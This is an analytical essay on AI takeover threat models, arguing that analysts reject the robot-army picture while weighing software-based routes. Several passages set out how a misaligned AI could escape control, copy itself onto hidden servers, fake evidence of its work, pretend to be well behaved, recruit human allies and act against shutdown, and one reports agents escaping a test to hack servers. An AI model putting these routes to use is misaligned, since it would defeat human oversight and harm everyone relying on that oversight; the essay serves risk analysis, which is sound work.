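# The robot-army picture of AI catastrophe and why risk analysts mostly reject it

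## The robot-army picture and how far risk analysts reject it

The robot-army picture is the idea that an AI catastrophe would be an open war between armed robots and humans. Most people first meet AI risk in this form, through films, and newspapers have illustrated many articles on the subject with a metal soldier. Researchers at institutes, AI companies and government bodies worry that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could become too capable for anyone to stop. Most of them expect the trouble to begin with an AI using things that already exist, rather than with robots. They think an AI working against people would persuade or pay some of them to help, break into computers, and use pathogens and the institutions everyone already relies on.

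In *Domination*, the lawyer and writer Matthew Butterick quotes a US congressman who defended light regulation of AI by saying that its dangers do not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". Someone who defines the danger as a robot army can see that there isn't one and conclude that there is little to regulate. A reader who has learned that the picture is silly may make the opposite mistake and dismiss automated weapons too.

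*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the fear of a machine takeover to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world", and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to "take control" eventually. Neither warning involved soldiers. Those came from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured servants revolt and slaughter most of humanity. The play also brought the word "robot" into science fiction, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The film *The Terminator* (1984) supplied the modern image, in which a defence computer called Skynet sends machines to exterminate the human race.

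### Four claims in one picture

The picture bundles together several claims that have little to do with each other:

- The AI needs bodies, and specifically armed ones.
- It attacks out of malice, or because it has become conscious.
- The conflict is open, with two sides that know they are at war.
- Humans can see it coming and fight back, with some chance of winning.

A scenario can lack any one of these elements and keep the rest. A drone force that obeys a misaligned AI has physical bodies, but it needs no malice and might win before anyone organised a defence. A forged order that sends human soldiers to arrest a government creates open conflict without robots.

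Analysts also disagree among themselves about the third and fourth claims. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In the "decisive" one, which the paper treats as the conventional view, an uncontrollable superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) openly takes over. In the "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions pile up, security weaknesses multiply, economic and political structures erode, and the damage eventually passes a threshold beyond which society cannot recover. The decisive hypothesis keeps the open conflict of the robot-army picture but doesn't particularly need robots. In the accumulative hypothesis, there is no enemy to fight, and people might never notice that society could no longer recover.

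### What losing would mean

People use several terms for the outcome interchangeably, though they mean different things. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain power over the world's affairs that humans cannot take back. *Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside human control and humans would find it extremely difficult or impossible to regain it. *Disempowerment* means that humans lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they are killed. *Extinction* is the death of every human.

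Loss of control, human disempowerment and extinction can each happen without an AI takeover. A program that has copied itself onto rented servers where nobody can find it is out of control, but it may have no power over anything. Humans could become disempowered if companies and governments handed over one decision after another to AI and could no longer take them back. A human group could also use an AI's help to build a pathogen that kills everyone.

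Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition from the International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed review of the evidence, under which systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Its footnote adds that even when regaining control is impossible, the outcome need not be extinction; the possibilities range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, includes less severe cases by defining the risk as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing control of one model in one data centre for a few hours could meet that definition. The scenarios classed as loss of control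 vary just as widely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes both an AI that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers and gradual disempowerment.

A misaligned AI heading for a takeover would face three tasks, and they call for different resources.

*Gaining a position* means that the AI gets the access, money, permissions or followers it would need to do something large. People can still switch it off during this period. *Overcoming resistance* begins once people object. They can cut the power, make arrests, restore backups or send troops, and the AI has to deceive, outpace or disable them. *Surviving afterwards* requires somebody or something to keep supplying data centres with electricity, cooling and replacement chips after humans have stopped cooperating.

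The robot-army picture is almost entirely about overcoming resistance, but oddly, its two founding stories depend on the other tasks. Skynet gets its position from people, who connect it to everything and remove human decisions from strategic defence before it turns on them, rather than by building an army in secret. The robots of *R.U.R.* overcome all resistance but nearly die out, because the secret of making more robots died with the humans.

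### The standard rejection

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a single web page from the Future of Life Institute, sets out the usual case against the picture. The institute is a think tank that has worked on large-scale technological risk since 2014. The page begins with a headline about Stephen Hawking and the rise of the robots, the kind that makes AI researchers roll their eyes, and identifies three misconceptions in such articles, about consciousness, evil and robots.

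A machine does not have to be conscious to be dangerous, because the harm depends only on its behaviour. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. A machine can also have a goal in the relevant sense without any inner life, as a heat-seeking missile does. Nor does it have to be evil, since a machine that competently pursues a goal can do harm without malice. People who flood an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam bear the ants no ill will.

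As for robots, the Institute's claim is that a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". With the connection it might outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people do not understand. Even if robots were physically impossible, a rich enough AI could pay or manipulate humans to do its bidding without their knowing it. (The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about the most damaging people in history, who did it with words.)

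The replies on consciousness and evil seem right, and they don't depend on how clever the AI is. The reply on robots does, because every item on the list assumes an AI far better than people at the task in question. The argument therefore covers a superintelligence but leaves open what a very capable but not superintelligent system could do with an internet connection. It also shows only that a takeover wouldn't need robots, and an AI might still use them if they were available. Finally, the argument is limited to gaining a position and overcoming resistance. Hiring people works only while there are people willing and able to be hired, so it wouldn't help an AI that had killed or alienated them.

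The Institute does not treat armed machines as a joke, in any case. Further down the same page, "Should we develop lethal autonomous weapons?" heads into the list of controversies on which it wants readers to concentrate. (The page shows its age elsewhere, with a poll from 2015 on when human-level AI will arrive, but nothing in the argument about robots depends on that.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected instead to how people come to be discussing robot armies at all. In October 2007 he published an essay on what he called the logical fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* summarises his argument that a novelist invents and selects events for the sake of a story, so those events are not a sample of the real world and nobody can draw conclusions about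 it from them.

The longer version has more to it. A forecaster can spread probability over many futures and can admit ignorance. A storyteller has to commit to a single path and fill it with detail, and each added detail makes the whole less likely. Yudkowsky then puts the point in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the field of possibilities, so picking out one scenario among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. Ninety-eight bits would narrow the field to about four candidates, and a little more would settle the matter. Nearly all the work therefore lies in getting a scenario onto the shortlist, and someone who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped it. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

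The image of marching robots also leads people to ask who would win, instead of how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on the way developers build the first ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in 2002 that nobody makes films in which humankind dies out suddenly and without warning. Such films would be dull, but that is no reason to think sudden extinction is less likely than a battle that humans win.

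A plot needs a contest, so a film will include one whatever the facts are. This most weakens the claim that humans could see the catastrophe coming and fight back. It does much less to weaken the claim that the AI would use robot bodies, because a screenwriter's liking for robots isn't evidence either way about whether robots would matter. Butterick goes further than this reasoning supports. He describes a "Skynet fallacy" and argues that a fictional AI is inherently unlikely because its creators optimised it to be interesting on screen. The extra detail does make the whole scenario less likely, but the same is true of any detailed forecast, including those without robots. He makes a better argument when he asks why an AI would manufacture humanoid soldiers when simpler methods would use fewer resources.

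### The case that the films are roughly right

Skluug, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who worries about AI, argues that AI risk is like *Terminator* and that advocates deny it mainly out of embarrassment. On this account, they know people find the film silly, and they say AI risk is unrelated to it so that people won't find the risk silly too. Skluug claims no expertise but bases the argument on quotations that anyone can check.

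The films and the research share two main premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, also acts without malice. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it classes humans as a threat and acts to protect itself. Researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the general pattern, in which very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, including staying switched on. Analysts who reject the robot-army picture often object that real AI would not be spontaneously evil, which is true but does not distinguish the research from the films.

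The second part of *What Failure Looks Like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes AI systems that come to seek influence and then fail all at once. A Vox article presented this as an AI disaster that would not look like *Terminator*, and took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that this was a mistake. He meant influence over resources in general, and he gave "controls the military" as a central example. He acknowledged that this part of his essay "really is more like Terminator".

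Sam Harris made a similar concession while dismissing the film when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2018. He said there was obviously "some possible path" to armies of malicious robots, but the worry wasn't about spontaneous malevolence.

skluug does give some ground. The time-travelling assassin is absurd, and the war is a broadly fair fight in which the machines never do anything especially clever. But an AI that fought more cleverly would make the real danger worse than the film, which is a strange reason to call the film alarmist.

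Risk analysts reject the four claims to different degrees. Nobody on either side of the argument defends the claim that the AI would be malicious, and few defend the idea of a fair fight. The decisive hypothesis still allows for open conflict. Analysts reject the idea that an AI would have to start with robot bodies, but Christiano plainly thinks an AI might end up in command of armed forces.

### What the threat lists name

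Another test of the word "mostly" is what governments and companies have decided to prepare for. Three lists carry some authority.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, dates from July 2025. It gives developers a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter assuming it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies, those with the most advanced models.

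The second list is from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who worked on it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* gives the list's headings.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish their own safety framework. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) reports that leading developers generally test models for particular dangerous capabilities. Chin also lists the threats on which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, records a consensus. Companies revise their frameworks often, so this is the position as of September 2025. Chin also identifies six catastrophic risks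 that the research literature commonly discusses.

| List | Dangers named | Place of robots |
|---|---|---|
| EU code (European Commission) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | None among the four risks; control of physical systems appears as a possible source of risk |
| International report (headings from IISD) | Malicious use: crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions: unreliability, loss of control. Systemic risks: labour market, human autonomy | No heading |
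| Frontier Model Forum (from Chin) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; advanced autonomous behaviour | No heading |
| Research literature (from Chin) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; geopolitical risk | No heading |

So robots are not a headline danger in any of these documents, though they do appear one level down in the EU code. The code separates risks from the sources that might give rise to them, and it lists fourteen model capabilities among the sources. Offensive hacking is first, persuasion and deception are fourth, and the capability "to control physical systems" is last. A further list, of circumstances that make a model more dangerous, includes its access to physical systems such as critical infrastructure. The code thus treats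 a robot as one of the things a model might get hold of on the way to some other harm.

Loss of control has moved furthest from theory into law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation company Apollo Research, find it in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, and the EU code. The mechanisms analysts describe mostly involve software and don't require an AI to move physical objects. For example, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues think such scenarios may arise if systems learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

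In February 2026, Computer Weekly reports, Bengio and colleagues also judged that AI systems could not yet create a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how they might. That summer, AI agents in a test at OpenAI got onto the internet and spent days hacking into another company's servers, with no robots involved. The agents were brought back under control, so the episode probably doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control, but it came much closer than the February judgement might lead one to expect.

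### What researchers thought in 2020

Lists show what institutions prepare for. Only one survey has asked researchers how likely they find specific scenarios, and it is now dated. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in August 2020 to 135 people at the leading AI safety and governance organisations, plus some independent researchers, and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, roughly one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause.

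Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single system that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, many systems that seek influence and then fail catastrophically, and systems that pursue easy-to-measure goals until people have permanently lost some of their influence. The other two were war and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.) The median for the three misalignment scenarios combined was 50%.

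The survey's figure for war, around a tenth, refers to a war between humans that developments in AI make worse. The immediate cause is what humans deliberately do with "AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons". Robots could fight in such a war on behalf of governments, but the survey had no separate category for machines fighting humanity. A respondent who expected that would have had to put it under one of the misalignment scenarios, most naturally the influence-seeking one, which the survey took from Christiano's essay and in which he counts control of the military as a central example. The survey can't be used to estimate how many researchers rejected the robot-army picture, because it sorted catastrophes by who or what went wrong, whatever the weapon.

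The survey is shaky evidence even on the questions it covered. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents put at least two scenarios at 10% or lower. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The sample came from organisations that exist partly because their staff take AI risk seriously. A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that the definition technically covered a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The survey team agreed that they should have been clearer and advised people to treat the results as signposts.

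Larger polls have focused on the overall risk. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the median machine-learning researcher in its survey put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. Clarke, replying to a reader in 2022, noted that surveys of this type had so far asked for the overall odds of very bad outcomes and had not covered scenarios in detail. The 75 people surveyed in August 2020 answered before ChatGPT was released and might answer differently today.

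### How much a missing category proves

Most AI threat lists are organized by harm or failure, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control. Robots would enter later, as something the failure spreads to, so they could still matter a lot even though they aren't among the main entries. Similarly, an insurer's list of the causes of house fires will include wiring, cookers and candles but not curtains, which burn in many house fires and help to spread them.

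Scope also explains some of the absence. The EU code addresses companies that sell general-purpose models, and the AI Act, the law to which the code belongs, does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover the largest stock of armed machines. Company lists lean towards risks that a developer can test for before release. Chin chose the first three of the six risks because they are the basis of the capability tests that leading labs typically run. It is fairly clear how to test whether a model can find a software vulnerability, but much less clear how to test whether it could take command of an army in ten years' time.

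The drafters don't claim that their lists are complete, either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU code a company must always assess the four named risks and must also look for others. The lists are also not independent. The EU drafters state that they took international approaches into account when they chose their four risks, so some of the agreement between lists comes from people reading each other's lists.

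The absence of robot armies from these lists does show which dangers people with limited staff and money chose to examine first. Under the EU code, a developer of a leading model must always assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack or manipulate a population, and whether it could escape its operators' control. No such standing duty exists for robot forces. This is decent evidence that the drafters thought the other dangers were nearer, or at least easier to do something about. The lists are not evidence either way about what an AI would do with an army that humans had already built and automated.

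## Why robots are a poor resource to start with

People can still switch off a misaligned AI that has only begun to act against them, so at that stage it needs resources it can get in large numbers, quickly, secretly and without much new help from people. Robots do badly on all four counts. Copies of a computer program do far better on number and speed, and better by a smaller margin on secrecy and human help.

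### How many robots there are

The robots in films are mostly humanoids, and real humanoids are rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts the total at 16,000, and the broadcaster CGTN (2026) cites an estimate of about 18,000 from another firm, IDC. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, found only about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, but it counted only machines for industrial and professional service use, leaving out consumer and military ones.

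Sales have grown quickly since then. In *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two conflicting figures for the same six months: 19,100 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports a later Counterpoint count of more than 38,000 for the year to the end of September. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for all of 2026.

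Few of these machines do much work. More than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's half-year count went into entertainment, research or the production of training data, with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant, the IFR's secretary general told Reuters. The largest vendor, AGIBOT, expects to have about 1,000 in one group of Chinese theme parks by the end of the year. An AI that seized every humanoid would therefore probably control fewer than 100,000 machines, many of them used for dancing or guiding tours.

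A broader definition of "robot" gives much larger numbers. The IFR reports a stock of five million industrial robots and more than 600,000 new installations in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). But a typical industrial robot is an arm on a fixed base, which can't chase anyone. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers also made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 16 million drones (*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026). Drones are the exception, since they move freely and armies already arm them. But an AI would be hijacking those drones rather than building them, so the threat would depend on what humans had done with their own forces.

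### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could come to rival humanity in number without having bodies. To show that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, he assumes the AIs can do no more than roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would do so to other essays.

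The numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power a human-level AI might require. Karnofsky assumes that such a system arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the training total by the running rate gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computation used to train one system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

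Karnofsky estimates that this many copies would amount to over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money, rent more servers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

The comparison with the US armed forces is a little misleading because the copies can't carry a rifle or hold a bridge. They correspond to an army's planners, engineers, analysts and clerks. The comparison with Google is closer. It suggests an opponent that could out-plan and out-research any human organisation, but leaves open how it would carry out its plans.

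Some of the assumptions have aged. Karnofsky described 2036 as "on the soonish side", but it no longer looks especially soon. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes AI systems that have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems, and AI company researchers who have largely stopped writing their own code. An earlier date weakens the argument. Karnofsky points out that a later arrival would make his numbers larger, because more computing power would be available, so an earlier one would make them smaller. If a human-level system took 10²⁸ calculations to train, and each copy needed as much computing power to run as he assumed, there would be about 3 million copies. That is roughly the size of the US armed forces instead of a hundred times larger.

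The assumption that running a system is very cheap compared with training it has also weakened. Since 2024, developers have got much of their progress by letting models work through a problem at length before answering, so a hard task can take many times more computing than a quick reply. If each copy needed 100 times Karnofsky's figure, 300 million copies would again shrink to 3 million. Both changes together would leave about 30,000, which is a large company. (Engineers also keep finding cheaper ways to run a model of a given ability, and that pushes the number back up.)

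Karnofsky himself acknowledged another simplification, the assumption that human-level AI would arrive as one system from one enormous training run. So far, AI abilities have developed unevenly, with coding and mathematics well ahead of many others. There may never be a single day when an AI that can fully replace a remote worker appears and hundreds of millions of copies start running.

These corrections change the total by a factor of up to 10,000, so "several hundred million" deserves very little confidence. The underlying point is more reliable. Whoever has paid to train a system can run many copies of it at once, which nobody can do with a robot.

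### Ten million robots and ten million copies

If humanoid makers shipped 50,000 machines in 2026, as Counterpoint expects, and doubled their output every year, they would ship 100,000 in 2027, 800,000 in 2030 and 6.4 million in 2033. Yearly output would pass ten million in 2034, after eight doublings. Starting from 10,000, it would take ten doublings. A fivefold difference in the starting figure shifts the date by only about two years, so the disagreements between market researchers hardly matter here.

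The growth rate matters far more, and forecasts of it differ widely. IDC (2026) expects just over 510,000 robots to ship in 2030, which implies slower growth than annual doubling. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, but they don't trust the trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

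Others think a determined effort could go much faster. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd looks at converting car factories, as the US did in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing around 1,500 kg. If half of that weight went into 80 kg robots, the factories would make roughly 840 million a year. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took up the wartime comparison and guessed at a tenfold increase each year if countries believed humanoids were the key to victory.

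| Growth in yearly output | Where the rate comes from | Years from 50,000 to ten million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | Kokotajlo's wartime guess | 2.3 |
| Doubling every six months | Humanoid trend for 2022–2025, from Denain and Rivière | 3.8 |
| 2.8-fold each year | US fighter planes in the Second World War, from Denain and Rivière | 5.1 |
| Doubling each year | The example above | 7.6 |
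| About 1.8-fold each year | IDC's forecast for 2030, continued at the same rate | 9.1 |

The top row seems too optimistic. Todd's calculation treats robots as a quantity of metal, but metal isn't what would run out first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that trade a motor's speed for the force to move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present output of the scarcest kinds would cover only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every other buyer went without. They imagine robots becoming good enough at the end of 2027 to set off enormous demand, and conclude that factories could plausibly be making 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. That still assumes robots that can do most manual work, which today's can't. (One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* allows 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and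 100 million or more good robots.)

Starting more copies of a program takes far less time than building more robots. Suppose an AI's files total one terabyte and the servers have links of 100 gigabits per second. Copying the files from one server to another takes 80 seconds. If each running copy starts one more every ten minutes, including transfer and start-up, the number of copies passes ten million after 24 doublings, or four hours.

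Those four hours depend on somebody having enough idle servers to run ten million copies. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, that means about a million chips like Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022 and performs around 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Companies do own that many chips, but they bought them to use. Once an AI had filled all the capacity it could rent or steal, it would have to wait for people to build more data centres, much as it would have to wait for robots. Software's head start therefore comes mostly from the servers humans have already built.

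### What a robot factory would give away

Building robots in secret would be much harder than building them slowly. Denain and Rivière estimate that to produce ten million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Construction would take around 40,000 workers, and running the plants another 40,000 to 120,000. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if the budget is unlimited, and typically two years or more elsewhere.

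The supply chain would attract attention even if the buildings didn't. Anyone who wanted a few million robot soldiers would have to outbid every robot maker in the world for reducers, and the losing bidders would want to know why. Vedomosti reports that five companies ship about 85% of all humanoids, so there are few places to watch. Humanoid counts for the first half of 2026 differ by more than 10,000, so a few thousand robots might go missing without anyone noticing, but people would notice a few million.

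An AI could have robots built in plain view and hide only their purpose. Karnofsky imagines AIs helping people manufacture large numbers of robots with back doors, hidden ways for the AIs to take control later. Workers would build the robots and customers would buy them for ordinary reasons. This plan deals well with the need for secrecy and human help, but it would be slow. The AI would have to wait years for enough robots to be sold, and every inspection or software update in that time would give somebody a chance to find the back door.

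Robots might eventually build more robots. Binder argues that if AI can do the cognitive work of humans, a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this possibility aside because it matters only once many capable robots are already at work. An AI in a weak position can't skip to that point, because human workers have to build the first few waves of robots.

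Software needs human help too, since servers require electricity, cooling and repairs. But engineers already provide these around the clock for ordinary customers, so an AI running on those servers doesn't have to ask for additional help.

### Hiding first, acting openly later

Secrecy matters so much here because of a takeover scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in chapter 6 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, divides the takeover into four stages. First, researchers build an AI that grows increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then does most of the work of improving itself and becomes far more capable than people. In the third stage, covert preparation, it works out a long-term plan, pretends to be well behaved and, if necessary, escapes from human control. In the last stage, overt implementation,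 it is strong enough to carry out the plan without hiding.

While the AI prepares covertly, its main protection is that nobody has a reason to switch it off, and an army of robots would give people one. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, likewise expects a superintelligence to avoid causing any concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. MIRI thinks any visible activity before then would more likely be meant to cause chaos or distract people. It also expects the AI to acquire more hardware, meaning computers to think with.

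Bostrom's division works best for the kind of AI he had in mind, one with "superpowers" in areas such as strategy, hacking and persuasion, meaning abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Such a system could presumably choose when to start acting openly. Karnofsky's AIs are only as clever as people, and for them hiding and acting openly are harder to separate. He describes a group of AIs that people can see gathering resources and breaking some rules, though it remains unclear how large a threat they pose. Other countries might hesitate to attack the group, as they hesitate to attack many small states. Robots and drones could be useful to the AIs as guards at that point, well before any final battle.

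Some people who worry about AI sum up their view as "Stuxnet, not Skynet". Stuxnet was malware that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site damage themselves while the technicians' screens showed normal readings. These people are partly replying to sceptics who see no route from a computer program to the end of humanity, and partly objecting to the usual answers, which tend to involve nanotechnology. They argue that a good enough strategist could end humanity by combining ordinary drones, malware and pathogens. Their favourite precedent is the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. The Spaniards had steel, gunpowder and more resistance to disease, but otherwise they fought ordinary battles and sieges and upset a fragile balance of power.

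In the scenario that goes with the slogan, an AI that advises an AI company on how to train its models gradually takes charge of the company, without anyone quite realising. It breaks into rival laboratories and makes their systems loyal to itself. The laboratories and governments keep racing one another, and governments automate their economies and armies so as not to fall behind. When the AI finally acts, it controls everything its overseers see.

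This explains well why an AI might not need to own any robots at first. But the slogan exaggerates the contrast, since by the end of the story robots run the armies and military drones may do the killing.

The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently good strategist". Even a brilliant plan needs somebody or something to carry it out, so critics reply that people could block the danger by keeping weapons, laboratories and factories under firm human control, however clever the AI became. Defenders answer that people might only believe they had control, as the technicians at Natanz did. That is plausible for one site, but fooling every army and laboratory for years would be much harder. Stuxnet isn't an encouraging precedent, because security researchers discovered it in 2010 and Iran went on enriching uranium.

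### Could people just switch it off?

The obvious objection to an army of software is that people can cut off power to the buildings that house its servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make it harder for AIs to defeat humanity. If everyone could see that AIs were trying to do so, he writes, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are.

His answer is that the AIs would first need an "AI headquarters", by which he means property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and make military equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

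- Human allies, won over by deception, threats or promises, could buy property and rent servers in their own names. To the authorities it would all belong to people.
- AIs at a large company could exploit holes in its security and fake the evidence of their work, so that the company's own servers became the headquarters.
- AIs that already operated drones and other equipment for an army could defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government.

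Karnofsky thinks a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs might be even more dangerous, because spare computing power would be everywhere, with little competition for it. One escaped AI could make a few copies of itself on hacked servers, recruit helpers, and pay for more servers by trading on financial markets. To outsiders, the operation might look like an ordinary investment firm.

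Faking work is the most convincing of these suggestions. A server uses about as much electricity on a secret project as on an authorised one, so the company couldn't detect the project from its power bill. It would have to inspect what the AIs were computing, and it might well be relying on other AIs to do that. Renting servers through human allies also seems feasible, since customers rarely have to turn up in person.

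Hundreds of millions of AI copies would need too much power to hide in a bunker, even if chips were ten times as efficient. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could keep "a huge population in a relatively small space", perhaps underground, but on his own figures, 300 million copies would need about 30 million H100-type chips. These would draw more than 20 gigawatts before cooling, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. A hidden site with 10,000 chips is much more realistic. It would draw about 7 megawatts and could run 100,000 copies, a workforce comparable in size to Intel's.

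A hundred thousand skilled workers who never sleep would be a formidable opponent, but they wouldn't rival humanity in number. Karnofsky's argument needs both an enormous population and safety from shutdown, and the same copies can't easily have both. Most of the copies run in large, well-known data centres, where people could shut them down, and only a small population is safe. His scenario works only if the copies in the data centres keep working for people, causing no more than scattered trouble, until the headquarters is ready, and then change sides more or less together.

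So the case depends on whether AIs would coordinate against humans on a very large scale without being found out, and Karnofsky mostly assumes that they would. He relies on the same assumption when he considers a balance of power, in which many companies and governments have their own AIs. He replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs shared goals that humans didn't and were willing to cooperate with each other. That is true, but if even some of the AIs remained loyal, people would have millions of tireless investigators to search for the other AIs' headquarters.

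Karnofsky's argument is stronger against people who expect to see trouble coming and stop it early. He compares the situation to a revolution, where the population mostly avoids hopeless attacks and then moves quickly when it sees a chance to win. The comparison is fair, although governments crush many revolutions. The OpenAI agents that got loose in the summer of 2026 give a little support to each side, since people regained control of them, but only after several days.

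Even with a secure headquarters, the AIs would still have to defeat everyone else. Karnofsky lists three ways they might do this, separately or in combination. They could break into enough computers to disable or control other people's equipment, use an extremely powerful weapon such as a pathogen, or build overwhelming amounts of military equipment. Building military equipment would involve all the same difficulties as building robots, including the factories, the gears and the months of construction, at a site that people may already suspect. But he doesn't expect the AIs to depend on their own production. He thinks that, by default, people will have put AIs in charge of large numbers of robots and weapons long before then because it is profitable.

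## Persuasion

An AI with no robots and only a few hidden servers could still talk to people. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord grants that such a system could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but he thinks these are exactly what it would need to seize control. He points out that the most damaging people in history, such as Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, used words to convince millions of others to win "the requisite physical contests" for them. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020) reprints the passage.

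The comparison shows that someone can command physical force without being physically strong. None of the three could have beaten a regiment alone, so lacking a body doesn't make a program harmless.

Ord's examples show much less about how far words can take a newcomer. Hitler had a party and a uniformed militia that attacked its opponents, Stalin controlled appointments in the Communist Party, and Genghis Khan led cavalry. They needed words to build these organisations, but afterwards their armed followers could use force against anyone who remained unconvinced. Ord also chose only people who succeeded, while most gifted speakers who want to rule a country never come close.

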